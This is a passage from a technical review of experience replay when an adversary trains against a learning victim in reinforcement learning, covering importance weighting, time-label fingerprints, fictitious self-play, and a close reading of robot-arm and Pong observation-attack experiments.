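For experience replay, Lin required that the environment stay fixed or change only slowly. A learning victim breaks that condition because the adversary's transition rule depends on the victim's policy, which changes as the victim learns.

### The victim as part of the transition rule

Let P(s′ | s, a, v) be the probability that the simulator moves from state s to state s′ when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v. The adversary does not choose v, so the probability that its own action leads to s′ is an average over the victim's choices:

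P_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π(v | s) × P(s′ | s, a, v)

The corresponding rule for an Atari game, P(s′ | s, a), does not depend on a victim's policy π, so a stored transition remains a fair sample of the game however old it is. As *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) explains, the current policy enters a one-step target only at the next state.

An adversary with a frozen victim is in the same position, since π is constant even if the victim acts at random. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), single-agent algorithms suffice against an opponent that does not learn, but can fail against one that adapts to the history of the game. If the victim remembers earlier steps, the state must therefore include the contents of its memory. For attacks on observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning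 against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that a repeated calculation using the most damaging permitted observation in every state converges to the frozen victim's worst-case value.

If the victim learns, P_adv changes although the simulator does not. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formally states that an agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy and the objective environment stay fixed, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) calls data collected before such a change "off-environment" because it in effect comes from a different environment.

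An adversary that samples uniformly and doesn't account for changes in the victim learns to attack a mixture of the victim's past versions. Suppose it tried a push 900 times while the push worked 60% of the time, and 100 times after the rate had dropped to 10%. The success rate in memory is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 55%. The versions on which the adversary used the push most get the most weight, and those are probably the ones that were vulnerable to it.

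The size of the error depends on how much the victim's policy has changed. Suppose the old and new victims' action probabilities have a total variation distance of 0.02 in every state, so their choices can be matched to agree 98% of the time. Over a ten-step attempt, they make the same choices throughout with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the success rate of any ten-step attack can have changed by at most 18 percentage points. For a 100-step attack, the same bound is 87 points, which is too loose to be useful.

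### Reweighting 100 stored attempts

The importance weight, which is the current probability of the victim's action divided by its old probability, can correct the estimate. Suppose an attempt consists of a single push, after which the victim either missteps and falls or recovers. The old victim misstepped 60% of the time, and the memory holds 60 successes and 40 failures. After further training, the victim missteps 10% of the time.

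| Outcome | Stored attempts | Old probability | Present probability | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 10 |
| Failure | 40 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 90 |

The weighted successes make up 10 of 100, so the estimate is the correct 10%. If the program had kept only the 60 successes, their total weight would be 10, and the normalised estimate would be 10/10, or 100%. Lowering all the weights by the same factor would not help, because the factor cancels. Keeping a count of all 100 tries would fix this simple estimate, since the program could divide by 100 instead. In a continuous state space, however, almost no push recurs exactly, and a value network needs the failed examples themselves.

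In this example, the victim's policy gives the 10% directly. The weights become useful when a misstep causes a fall only some of the time, because the fall rate can't be calculated from the policy alone. An old memory can then be more informative than a fresh one. Even in this simple example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3 for 100 new attempts, because the old victim fell more often and the memory therefore contains more successful attacks.

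Reweighting old attempts does not help an adversary exploit weaknesses that the victim has acquired since those attempts were recorded. If the old victim never made a particular mistake, the memory contains no successful attempts at exploiting it. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against an adversary that had been beating it from the ground, and the victim learned to resist. When they ran the attack method again, they found a new adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim. Reweighting the first adversary's attempts could hardly have uncovered that attack, so an adversary needs fresh attempts however well it corrects its old ones.

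The correction also requires access to the victim. A program that trains both agents can store the old probability and compute the new one by running the victim's network on the stored state, without using the simulator. An outside attacker sees only the victim's actions and would have to query it repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. If the victim is deterministic, the program can give the entry full weight if the victim would still take the stored action, and zero weight otherwise.

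Another approach avoids weights by including the victim's action in the value estimate. The adversary learns Q(s, a, v), for which an old transition is still valid because P(s′ | s, a, v) belongs to the simulator. The target for an unfinished episode is

y = r + γ max_a′ Σ_v′ π_now(v′ | s′) Q(s′, a′, v′)

and only the current victim policy appears in it. In the example, the push has value 1 with a misstep and 0 with a recovery, and averaging these with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.1. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that Q-learning still converges when the value function includes the opponent's action in this way. The cost is a larger function to learn, and the program still needs the victim's present probabilities.

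This approach suits attacks on observations particularly well. A false observation affects the next state only through the victim's action, so one stored step is evidence about every false observation that would lead to the same action.

### Weights over many steps

One-step Q-learning needs the ratio for only one victim action at a time, while a method that scores a whole attempt needs the product of the ratios at every step. If the new victim is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of ten stored actions, the attempt's weight is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. If the ratio is 0.8 at each step, the weight is about 0.11.

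Small changes in the victim can therefore make a long attempt nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the old victim chose evenly between two actions at each step, and the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1, and their squares average 1.04. For attempts of n steps, the average squared weight is then 1.04^n. A common estimate of how many fresh attempts a memory is worth divides the number of stored attempts by this average. By this estimate, 1,000 stored attempts are worth about 680 fresh ones if they last ten steps, and about 20 if they last 100.

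*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in game-playing programs. Importance sampling over whole trajectories gives high-variance feedback, especially in games with many steps, and neural networks learn poorly from it. Some attackers of language models use an objective called trajectory balance, which can learn from another attacker's prompts without importance sampling. However, a score recorded against an old victim can still be wrong for the current one.

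### Rewards that go out of date

In the robot-arm framework of Laux and colleagues, the victim does not act during the adversary's steps, so the adversary's transitions do not depend on the victim's policy π. Only the stored reward, −V(s′), goes out of date.

The program trains the adversary for a block of episodes while the victim only collects data, and then trains the victim for another block. A reward is therefore current when the adversary starts training on it, and becomes stale during the victim's next block. Suppose the adversary once reached position A when V was 2, and stored a reward of −2. It later reached position B when V was 5, and stored −5. If the victim has since mastered A and its value has risen to 9, the stored rewards still make A look like the harder position. Recomputing them gives −9 for A and −5 for B, which correctly ranks B as harder.

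Recomputation requires one evaluation of the victim's value network for each sampled transition. The adversary's memory is then as valid as a deep Q-network's, provided V is accurate. In positions that the victim has rarely faced, V may be inaccurate both before and after the update.

A reward based on an observed event, such as a fall, needs a different correction. In the observation attacks of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's reward. The stored reward is still correct for the step that took place, so there is nothing to recompute. But the expected reward for the adversary's action has changed, because it averages over the victim's possible actions, whose probabilities are now different. The program should therefore reweight the entry.

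### Shorter memories and measured drift

Deleting old data is the simplest remedy. Early work on multi-agent learning used short buffers of recent data or disabled replay, but Foerster and colleagues point out that both choices make learning less efficient and risk making it unstable. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) describes the trade-off for a single agent. A small buffer leaves successive updates correlated, while a large one can supply data from parts of the state space that no longer matter. The study tested eight capacities between 500 and 250,000 transitions. With the heavier of two replay settings, the agents with capacities of 500 and 1,000 did worst.

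*Policy as Data* (2026) separates the errors in a method that trains a policy on stored advantages. Averaging over a longer window of data reduces the variance of the estimate but increases the mismatch between old and new data, which can bias the result towards older policies. Variance is a serious problem for an adversary that rarely succeeds, because a short window may contain no successes.

Age is also a crude measure of validity. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, tests stored data by how far the current policy has drifted from the one that produced them. Older data failed this test more often, but some of the newest data failed too, and the ages of accepted and rejected data overlapped. An adversary could apply a similar test to its victim. If the walking robot has learned to withstand pushes from the left but still reacts the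 same way to pushes from the right, the adversary should discount its stored attempts from the left and keep those from the right, even if both are equally old.

*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) also accounts for changes in the environment when setting priorities. On four simulated-robot tasks with changing conditions, it reports an 11.5% improvement over the best existing replay methods, and 22.5% under an extreme shift. A learning victim may be harder to handle than these tasks because it changes in response to the adversary's attacks.

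### Weights and time labels in StarCraft

Foerster and colleagues tested importance weights and time labels in the video game *StarCraft*. Each agent controlled one marine, saw only the part of the map around it, and learned its own Q-function. Teams of three or five fought equal numbers of marines run by the game's built-in program. The experiment concerns cooperation, since only the teammates learned and the enemy was fixed. But the effect on the memory is the same, because each agent's stored transitions depend on its teammates' changing policies.

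The agents trained for 2,500 episodes, and their chance of taking a random action fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500. After each new episode, the program drew batches of whole episodes uniformly from the memory. The weighted version multiplied each loss by the importance weight for the actions of all the other agents. To limit the variance, the experimenters clipped the weights to between 0.01 and 2, raised them to the power 1/(n − 1) for n agents, and divided them by their running average.

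These adjustments introduce bias. In the 60-of-100 example, clipping the failures' weight from 2.25 to 2 raises the estimated success rate from 10% to 11%. The power would have no effect with one adversary and one victim, but for a team of five it is a fourth root, which turns a ratio of 0.0001 into 0.1. The ratio was also approximate in this task because no agent saw the full state.

The second remedy, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint, adds the training iteration and the current rate of random actions to each agent's observation. The policies in the memory come from successive stages of a single training run, so a time label is enough to place an entry in that sequence, even though a complete description of the other agents would need all their network weights. The network can then learn that an action had different values early and late in training, instead of averaging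 them.

Replay without any correction did better than no replay in every setting, so the benefits of reuse outweighed the harm from stale data. With networks that had no memory of earlier steps, adding weights to replay improved results slightly, and adding labels improved them greatly. With recurrent networks, which remember earlier steps, neither helped in the three-marine battles, but labels helped in the five-marine ones. A recurrent network can partly infer the stage of training from the behaviour it observes, for example when its teammates move at random. Combining weights with labels gave no additional benefit.

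The weights did poorly because the policies became nearly deterministic. Once random actions were rare, most stored actions were very unlikely under the current policies, so few entries contributed much to learning. Labels keep every entry in use, but they depend on values changing smoothly over time. An adversary must choose its attack with the newest label, for which it has the least data, and if the victim changed suddenly, data with older labels would poorly predict the current values.

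Stored data can also be labelled by opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that trains an agent against a population of other policies in varied environments. It chooses environments by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible result. This estimate becomes inaccurate if the opponent changes, so MAESTRO keeps a separate buffer of environments for each opponent policy. An adversary that kept a separate memory for each saved version of its victim would avoid mixing outcomes from different versions, but each memory would hold fewer attempts.

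### Memories that span past opponents

Sometimes an agent should train against the average of its past opponents. If an adversary and a victim each respond only to the other's latest policy, they can end up cycling through the same strategies. The victim learns to brace against pushes from the left, the adversary switches to the right, and as the victim adapts, its defence on the left weakens. In fictitious play, a procedure from game theory, each player instead responds to the average of the other's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies under this procedure converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

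*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) adapted fictitious self-play to neural networks. Each player has two memories. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, the first memory held the latest 200,000 transitions, from which the player learned a best response by Q-learning. The second was a reservoir of two million of the player's own best-response moves. Another network learned to imitate these moves and so approximate the player's average strategy. The player followed this average strategy in 90% of games and the best response in the other 10%.

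The long memory stays valid because it records only what the player did, not outcomes that depend on the opponent. It also helps keep the short memory valid, because each new best response shifts a long average only slightly. The players therefore change more and more slowly, and recent transitions remain close to valid.

The method reached an exploitability (the average payoff that a best-responding opponent can obtain) of 0.06 in Leduc poker. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a sliding window of recent moves, training diverged. They also trained a deep Q-network on the game, storing two million transitions in either a reservoir or a sliding window. Its strategy remained highly exploitable, and even the average of its strategies over time did not approach equilibrium. Enlarging the memory of transitions therefore did not replace the need to average the players' behaviour.

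Later evidence weakens the case for this design. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games in over 7,000 training runs and calculated exploitability exactly. Neural fictitious self-play did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation, which learn from fresh data. These methods limit the size of each update and, when well tuned, keep the policy fairly random. The study compared whole algorithms, so it does not isolate the effect of memory, but it suggests that limiting the size of both players' updates and keeping their policies fairly random may work as well as keeping a memory of their past play.

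Training against past opponents also leaves weaknesses in the victim. The victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked had trained for at least 680 million steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, and the adversary still learned to beat most of them. An engineer testing one finished victim has another reason to avoid averaging over its old versions, since an attack that works on a mix of them may fail on the finished one.

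### Data age and rare rewards in deep Q-learning

Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, measured the effect of old data when the environment stays fixed. They independently varied the number of stored transitions and the age of the oldest one, counted in updates to the learner. They mainly tested Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, on 14 Atari games. Its default memory held one million transitions, the oldest of which was 250,000 updates old.

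At that age limit, a memory of ten million raised the median score by 18%, and one of 100,000 cut it by 70%. With capacity fixed at one million, letting data reach an age of 2.5 million updates cut the score by 57%, while a limit of 25,000 raised it by 17%. Fresher data therefore helped even though the games never changed. But all agents made the same number of updates, so the one with the freshest data had to play ten times as many frames as the default. This may be impractical for an adversary if each attempt takes many resources.

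With a memory of ten million, tightening the age limit from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates improved most games but sharply reduced the scores on two games with rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Agents that sampled only from the newest policies seemed unable to find the reward. Rewards are also rare for an adversary facing a competent victim, which favours a long memory if the victim is frozen. If the victim learns, its training targets the attacks that succeeded, so the most valuable entries may be the first to go out of date.

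The benefit of a larger memory also depended on the learning target. Increasing the memory from one million to ten million transitions raised Rainbow's score by 29% but left the original deep Q-network's score unchanged. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to n-step returns, which add up n stored rewards before using a value estimate. Adding n-step returns to the deep Q-network made a larger memory useful, and removing them from Rainbow eliminated the gain. Prioritised replay made no significant difference to the gain.

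An n-step return would help an adversary because it passes credit for a fall directly to earlier pushes. But it also assumes that the actions in between are still representative. In an Atari game, those are the agent's own old actions, but for an adversary they also include the victim's responses. If a learning victim is now only 80% as likely to repeat each of three responses, the stored sequence is about half as likely as it was. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* notes that uncorrected multi-step targets become biased as the stored segments age, and treats the practical importance of this bias as an empirical question.

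### Instability and the number of attacks

Valid data can still destabilise a deep Q-network. *Learning to Play* (2026) counts replay as off-policy learning, which is one part of the "deadly triad". The other two are function approximation, here by a neural network, and bootstrapping, which uses one value estimate as the target for another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that although Q-learning can in principle use very old transitions, they are not guaranteed to be harmless with neural networks.

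A standard two-state example shows how this happens. Suppose a crude approximation gives the first state the value w and the second 2w. Moving from the first state to the second earns no reward, and neither does the next step, which ends the episode. Both states' correct values are therefore zero. With γ at 0.9, replaying the first transition moves w towards 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w, while replaying the second moves w back towards zero. If the program draws the first transition more than five times as often as the second, w grows without limit, even though both stored transitions are accurate.

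An adversary that uses Q-learning has this problem even against a frozen victim. If the victim learns, the stored next states are also wrong, and bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier actions. In Atari games, the danger may be smaller than the theory allows. Fedus and colleagues tested whether n-step returns make large memories useful because they reduce the influence of the bootstrapped estimate. When they reduced that influence directly in a one-step deep Q-network, a larger memory still brought no gain.

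An Atari player needs only one good policy, but an engineer looking for faults usually wants many different attacks. In the observation attacks that Zhang and colleagues analysed in 2020, a victim with a fixed policy has an optimal adversary that always gives the same false observation in the same state. Q-learning is thus well suited to finding one optimal attack. Weaker attacks that the final policy no longer uses may still reveal separate faults, and the replay memory may be the only record of them.

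## A robot-arm experiment that varied how attempts were replayed

Theory does not establish how much the sampling rule matters when an adversary and its victim learn together. In a 2019 master's thesis, Laux tested several rules on a robot arm that had to separate two entangled objects. The 2020 paper by Laux and colleagues includes the main experiment but not the sampling-rule tests.

### The task and the learning method

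The arm has seven joints and holds an S-shaped object hooked into an O-shaped one. The state consists of the seven joint positions, and an action is a small change to each of them. The victim policy succeeds if it moves the centres of the objects more than half a metre apart within a fixed number of steps and without a collision. Success earns a reward of 1, and any step without success or a collision incurs a small penalty that depends on the size of the movement. The penalty for a collision is the discounted sum of losing 1 point at every remaining step. If the discount factor γ were 0.9, the penalty would be 4.1 for a collision with five steps left and 1 for a collision at the last step.

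An engineer can set up only a few starting positions by hand, and a policy trained only on those may fail from others. Laux and colleagues used four positions for training and four slightly different ones for testing. Because the adversary creates new starting positions by moving the arm, the arm can always reach them.

Both agents learn by soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method for continuous actions. A deep Q-network finds the best action by comparing the values of all of them, which is impractical when an action is a list of seven real numbers. SAC trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and two others, the critics, to estimate Q. It also pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it continues to explore. For a stored transition, the critics' target is

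y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − c log π(a′ | s′) ]

where c sets the size of the bonus. The next action a′ is a new draw from the current policy, so the transition itself can come from an old one.

Training proceeds in cycles, as the algorithm in Laux and colleagues sets out:

1. The program puts the arm in a training position, and the adversary moves it for H steps. After each step, the program stores the transition in the adversary's buffer with the reward −V(s′), where V is the victim's current value estimate, and updates the adversary on minibatches from that buffer.
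2. The victim takes over from wherever the arm is. The program stores its transitions in a separate buffer but does not update it.
3. After K such episodes, the adversary stops learning. It still moves first and its transitions still go into its buffer, but the program now updates the victim after each of the victim's steps.
4. After K episodes of this kind, the cycle starts again.

The adversary does nothing while the victim acts, so the victim's stored transitions stay valid however much the adversary changes. But the adversary's stored rewards go out of date, as the previous section explained.

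Laux tried H at 1, 5 and 20 steps and K at 10, 100 and 1,000 episodes. Laux reports that all policies trained for 10,000 episodes, or 1,000 cycles when K is 10. But a cycle as described contains 2K episodes, so the runs with an adversary apparently took 20,000 episodes, all of which added data to the victim's buffer. The victim that trained alone had 10,000 episodes, so some of the adversary's benefit could come from the extra data.

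### Results with an adversary and uniform replay

The table gives the success rates that Laux and colleagues reported for the test positions in simulation. They trained ten policies for each setting and tested each policy 100 times. The figure after ± is the standard error, which reflects how much the ten policies differed. Without an adversary, the success rate was 17.0 ± 6.6%.

| Adversary's steps | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
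|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.2 ± 10.1% | 39.0 ± 12.3% | 18.2 ± 7.6% |
| 5 | 22.6 ± 7.0% | 31.8 ± 7.3% | 36.7 ± 6.2% |
| 1 | 39.7 ± 5.3% | 32.1 ± 4.8% | 35.0 ± 6.4% |

All nine settings did better than training without an adversary. The best reached 39.7%, ahead by about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, though picking the best of nine exaggerates the gain. Laux and colleagues conclude that every choice of K improved test results significantly, but two of the 20-step settings gained only one to three points, far less than their standard errors. They suggest that a single step worked well because the test positions are close to the training ones. A longer turn can take the arm to positions from which the victim learns little, such as ones where the objects are already apart.

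The real-arm test compared five policies trained without an adversary and five trained with one, with three runs per policy from each position. On the test positions, the policies trained without an adversary succeeded in 6 of 60 attempts (10.0 ± 6.1%), and those trained with one succeeded in 25 of 60 (41.7 ± 17.3%). The gap is large, but with only five policies in each group, it is about 1.7 times its standard error. On the training positions, the success rates were 80% without an adversary and 90% with one.

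The paper also includes a simpler task, in which a point must get through a maze. During training, the victim starts in a single square near the goal, and the adversary has 100 steps to move it elsewhere. In tests from all over the maze, the victim succeeded 28% of the time after training with an adversary that moved at random, little different from the 27% after training alone. After training with a learning adversary, it succeeded between 51% and 59% of the time. These rates are averages over five runs, and those with a learning adversary have standard errors of 12 to 14 percentage points.

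None of these results shows that replay helped, because every agent in the study used a replay buffer, including the victim that trained alone. Laux wrote out an on-policy version of the algorithm, which would have needed no buffer, but left testing it to future work. The gain from the adversary is evidence that training from harder starting positions helps, but an adversary without a replay buffer might have produced the same gain.

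### Conflicting figures for the 20-step adversary

The thesis and the paper give the same results for the training positions but different ones for the test positions. In the thesis, the test results for the 20-step adversary are identical to those for the one-step adversary, to the last digit, for all three values of K. The paper has different test results for 20 steps, and the table above uses those. Laux probably copied the one-step figures into the wrong table of the thesis.

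The mistake also affects the description of the real-arm test. Laux describes the policy used on the real arm as the best one from simulation and attributes it to the 20-step adversary with K at 10. The paper reports the same real-arm results but attributes the policy to the one-step adversary. The paper's attribution is more plausible, since it reports that the 20-step version reached only 20.2% in simulation. Neither document explains the change.

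### Sampling rules without an adversary

Laux illustrates the problem of rare successes with a robot that is rewarded for going through a narrow door into the next room and penalized for hitting a wall. If the robot rarely gets through, it may learn to stay where it is, and an adversary that starts it close to the walls makes this more likely. Replaying the few successful moves more often, as advantage-based replay does, might prevent this.

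Laux first tested the idea without an adversary, training only the victim with uniform replay, prioritised replay, and the exponential and max versions of advantage-based replay. Laux ran each of the three non-uniform rules with and without importance weights. The tests used two versions of the reward. The normal version gives a larger penalty for earlier collisions, so a policy scores better if it lasts longer, even if it still crashes. The version Laux calls sparse subtracts 1 for any collision, which removes most of this guidance.

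| Sampling rule | Sparse reward | Normal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78.8 ± 10.6% | 90.5 ± 4.8% |
| Prioritised | 77.4 ± 11.0% | 85.1 ± 5.2% |
| Prioritised, weighted | 77.4 ± 11.0% (doubtful) | 81.2 ± 6.3% |
| Exponential advantage | 90.4 ± 4.3% | 85.1 ± 3.5% |
| Exponential advantage, weighted | 96.4 ± 1.6% | 89.0 ± 2.7% |
| Max version | 32.6 ± 10.1% | 36.0 ± 9.7% |
| Max version, weighted | 40.4 ± 14.4% | 48.4 ± 7.2% |

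With the sparse reward, weighted advantage-based replay had the highest success rate, nearly 18 points above uniform replay. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Most of the uncertainty comes from the uniform runs, which varied widely, while nearly all the advantage-based runs ended well. Advantage-based replay may have prevented occasional bad runs more than it improved typical ones. With the normal reward, its lead disappeared, but its runs still began to improve earlier than the others. Laux takes this as a sign that the method helps while rewards are scarce.

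All these figures are from the last 100 training episodes, which used the training positions. Laux did not report the policies' results on the test positions, so the 96.4% is not evidence that the sampling rule helps a policy handle new situations.

The max version did badly under both rewards. Laux does not explain why, but a possible reason is that the rule almost never draws transitions that turned out worse than average. Collisions are such transitions, so the critics would see few examples of the moves that cause them and could overrate those moves. Importance weights reduce this bias. They raised the max version's success rate by 8 points under one reward and 12 under the other, and they also raised the success rate of exponential advantage under both. If advantage-based replay worked because it favours good outcomes, weights that partly cancel this preference should have made it worse.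 But the differences are small compared with the standard errors, and Laux does not report how strong the weighting was.

One entry in the sparse column is almost certainly wrong. Weighted and unweighted prioritised replay have the same success rate and standard error, but average returns of 0.66 and 0.55. Because a success scores 1 and a collision scores −1, the average return should be close to twice the success rate minus 1, as it is for the other six rules. A return of 0.66 would imply a success rate of about 83%. Laux also gives the number of runs as five in the text but ten in the captions.

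Prioritised replay did not convincingly beat uniform replay under either reward. It did much better on Atari, where *Prioritized Experience Replay* reports higher scores than uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. The two results do not contradict each other, because the arm is a single task with a different learning algorithm, but the Atari result is a poor guide to what prioritisation will do for a robot.

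### Sampling rules with an adversary

Laux then combined the adversary with weighted prioritised replay and weighted exponential-advantage replay, in three settings. The thesis compares all three with the same baseline row, although the number of steps and K differ. That row is correct only for the one-step adversary with K at 10. The table below instead uses the matching uniform-replay results for each setting. The result for the 20-step adversary comes from the paper, and the others appear in both the paper and the thesis. All figures are success rates on the test positions.

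| Adversary | Uniform | Prioritised | Exponential advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, K = 100 | 39.0 ± 12.3% | 21.8 ± 4.4% | 34.5 ± 4.3% |
| 5 steps, K = 1,000 | 36.7 ± 6.2% | 13.4 ± 3.8% | 42.8 ± 4.3% |
| 1 step, K = 10 | 39.7 ± 5.3% | 31.0 ± 8.7% | 22.0 ± 5.1% |

The clearest effects of changing the sampling rule were harmful. Prioritised replay did worse than uniform replay in all three settings. With the five-step adversary, it did 23 points worse, about three times the standard error of the difference. Exponential advantage gained 6 points with the five-step adversary, which is within the error, and lost almost 18 with the one-step adversary.

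The wrong baseline makes little difference to this conclusion, because the correct test figures for the longer adversaries are within three points of the wrong one. It matters more for success during training, which the thesis reports as 88.1% for all three settings. The correct values for the longer adversaries are 84.2% and 78.6%. Training figures are a poor basis for comparison in any case, because the starting positions depend on the adversary. A victim whose adversary finds harder positions will succeed less often in training even if it is the better policy.

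Because of the copying errors, no single row can be confirmed without the original data. The table supports at most the broad conclusion that neither sampling rule improved results consistently. The three settings differ in both the number of steps and K, so the results do not show which of the two determines how well a rule performs.

### Why the adversary's return fell

With exponential-advantage replay, the adversary's return peaked early and then fell to a very low level in both the 20-step and five-step settings. Prioritised replay produced a similar pattern in the 20-step setting. Some decline is normal because the victim improves and hard positions become scarcer, and the return also fell with uniform replay in the five-step setting, though slowly. In the one-step setting, the return curves were similar for all three replay rules.

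Laux attributes the deeper fall to the adversary, which often drove the arm into a collision early in its turn, even late in training. As evidence, Laux notes that this adversary took fewer steps in total than the one with uniform replay. This does not explain why the adversary learned to cause early collisions.

Stale rewards are one possible cause, though Laux did not test this. Suppose the victim nearly always crashes from some position early in training, so V is −4 there and the program stores a reward of 4 for the adversary's move. If the victim later learns to cope and V rises to 0.5, the same move should earn −0.5. Once the adversary's value estimates have adjusted to the new level, the stored move appears to have an advantage of about 4.5. Exponential-advantage replay would then draw it 90 times as often as an average move, and prioritised replay would also favour it because of its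 large error. Uniform replay would keep the same outdated reward but draw the move no more often than any other. With either of the first two methods, the adversary would spend much of its training on moves that used to be effective. Importance weights would correct the unequal sampling but leave the rewards outdated.

The one-step results weaken this explanation. A one-step adversary adds only one transition per episode, or about 20,000 over the whole run, so a buffer of ordinary size would never delete its oldest rewards. If stale rewards alone caused the fall, the one-step adversary should have shown it too. However, a single movement may be too short to reach a collision, which would make the effect of the same error less visible. Recomputing each stored reward from the latest V before use would test the explanation directly.

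The reward itself could also have caused the collisions. Positions just short of a crash are among the worst for the victim, so −V(s′) rewards the adversary for approaching them, and a rule that replays its best moves most often could lead it to crash. Laux does not say whether the adversary is penalized for its own collisions, and the formula for its reward includes no such penalty. He also does not give the size of the buffers or say whether the new sampling rules applied to the adversary's buffer, the victim's or both. If they applied only to the victim's, they could have affected the adversary only by changing the victim and its value estimates.

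A low return for the adversary did not always mean a worse victim. In the five-step run with exponential advantage, the adversary was among those that collapsed, yet the victim had the highest test success of all, at 42.8%.

### The published paper and later work

Laux and colleagues presented the paper at IROS, a robotics conference, in 2020. It contains the results for the different adversaries, the real arm and the maze. Advantage-based replay and the comparison of sampling rules appear only in the thesis, where Laux concludes that the method can speed up learning when positive rewards are sparse but needs more extensive testing.

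No one appears to have published a repeat of the sampling tests, with or without an adversary. Hu (2025), in *CAWR*, uses a method also called advantage-based prioritised experience replay, but for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of data without trying new actions. The policy learns by imitating stored actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage. It still partly imitates poor actions, and Hu derives an upper limit on the resulting error that grows with their share of the data and their distance from the good ones. Drawing poor actions less often reduces their share. Hu reports that combining this with loss functions less sensitive to poor actions produces better policies on a standard set of offline tasks. Because the data are fixed and no opponent adapts to the policy, we cannot infer from these results whether the rule would help an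 adversary whose victim is still learning.

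## Experiments with perturbed observations and actions

Laux's adversary finished its turn before the victim began to act. Other adversaries interfere at every step by falsifying what the victim observes or changing the action it takes. If the victim keeps learning under such an attack, the interference also ends up in the victim's own replay memory.

### An adversary with a replay memory in Pong

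*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* presents an adversary that uses prioritised replay to learn how to steer deep Q-networks playing the Atari game *Pong*. The eight victim networks had already learned to win the game, and their weights stayed fixed during the attack. The adversary is a neural network that receives the same input as the victim, the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a small change to each pixel. If the overall size of these changes exceeds a limit, the program shrinks them. It then adds them to the frames and feeds the result to the victim.

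The adversary's reward is 1 when the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's end line, and 0 otherwise. For training, the experimenters treated the adversary and the victim as a single deep Q-network that takes the true frames as input and outputs one value for each of six joystick actions. They trained these values to predict the new reward, using the usual targets of deep Q-learning, but adjusted only the adversary's weights. The error signal must pass backwards through the victim to reach the adversary, so the method needs access to the victim network's internals during training.

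The memory holds 100,000 transitions, and the program draws 32 at a time according to their temporal-difference errors. Each entry contains the true frames, the joystick action, the next frames and the new reward, but not the change to the pixels. The memory therefore records how *Pong* responds to the joystick, and would stay valid if the victim changed. The experimenters note that the adversary would need retraining after any update to the victim. The old transitions could serve for that, though the experimenters did not try it.

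Each victim then played 40,000 frames with each of five random seeds. Without an attack, the victims hit the centre about 100 times while trying to win. Under attack, they hit it about as often as networks trained from scratch for the new reward. The pixel changes in this test were visible but would not have hindered a human player. With a higher limit on the size of the changes, the results varied more between victims, and the experimenters suspect that training became unstable.

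The experimenters also tested a baseline in which a deep Q-network trained for the new reward chooses a target action, and a one-step gradient calculation alters the frames to make the victim take it. Against five victims trained for 80 million frames, the baseline induced the target action 86% to 95% of the time and scored about as well as the learned adversary. Against three victims trained for 200 million frames, it induced the target action only 49% to 61% of the time and scored lower than the learned adversary. The experimenters suggest that longer training and a different schedule of random play had made these three more resistant to gradient attacks.

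These results show that an adversary with a replay memory can take control of a good player. How much the memory contributed is unclear, because the experimenters did not vary its size or sampling rule, and the baseline also used a deep Q-network.

### Adversaries trained on fresh data

The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper also falsifies observations, but it learns by proximal policy optimisation and keeps no old data. It doesn't need access to the victim's gradients.

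Zhang and colleagues also trained victims in alternation with such an adversary, updating the victim and then the adversary, each on newly collected data. The table gives average rewards in four simulated robot tasks. The first column of attack results is for robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, which trains a value function and uses its gradients to choose the perturbation. The second is for the new adversary. The last two columns give the lowest reward that any of six types of attack produced. In the final column, the victim also has a recurrent network and is trained with a smoothing penalty, which discourages large changes in action after small changes in the observation.

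| Task | Ordinary victim, no attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Alternating training | Alternating training with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 976 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 2,213 | 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | 2,170 | 4,806 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | 33 | 3,765 |

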